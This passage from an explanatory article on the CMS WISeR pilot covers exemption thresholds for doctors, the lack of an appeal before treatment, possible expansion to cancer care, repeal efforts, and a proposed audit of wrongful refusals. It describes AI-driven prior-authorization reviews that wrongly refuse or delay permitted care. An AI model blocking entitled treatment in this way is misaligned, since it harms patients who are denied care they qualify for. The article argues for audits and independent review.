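The pilot adjusts its checks to a doctor's record. Since July 2026, doctors can be exempt from the checks if they made at least 10 requests and the company approved at least 90 percent of them. This avoids reviews where errors are unlikely. But a doctor who makes exactly 10 requests misses the threshold after two refusals, even if both refusals were wrong.

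The lack of an appeal before treatment would matter much more if the pilot expanded. EFF reports that a planning document from June 2025 considered adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS centre in charge of WISeR, said in 2026 that the agency wasn't currently considering changes to the list of services. An independent doctor should automatically review any refusal of cancer treatment within days, because winning an appeal later can't undo a tumour's growth.

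Congress may end the pilot first. In July the Senate declined to take up a resolution to repeal it, but the temporary spending law that lets the pilot continue expires on 11 December 2026.

If the programme continues, the public will need better figures. Humata and Cohere Health, which covers Texas, both referred questions about the programme's data to CMS, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. CMS says it will audit the companies regularly. If it audited 400 randomly chosen refusals from each company and published the results, it could estimate each company's rate of wrongful refusals to within about 4 percentage points. The estimate would also cover refusals that no doctor challenged.
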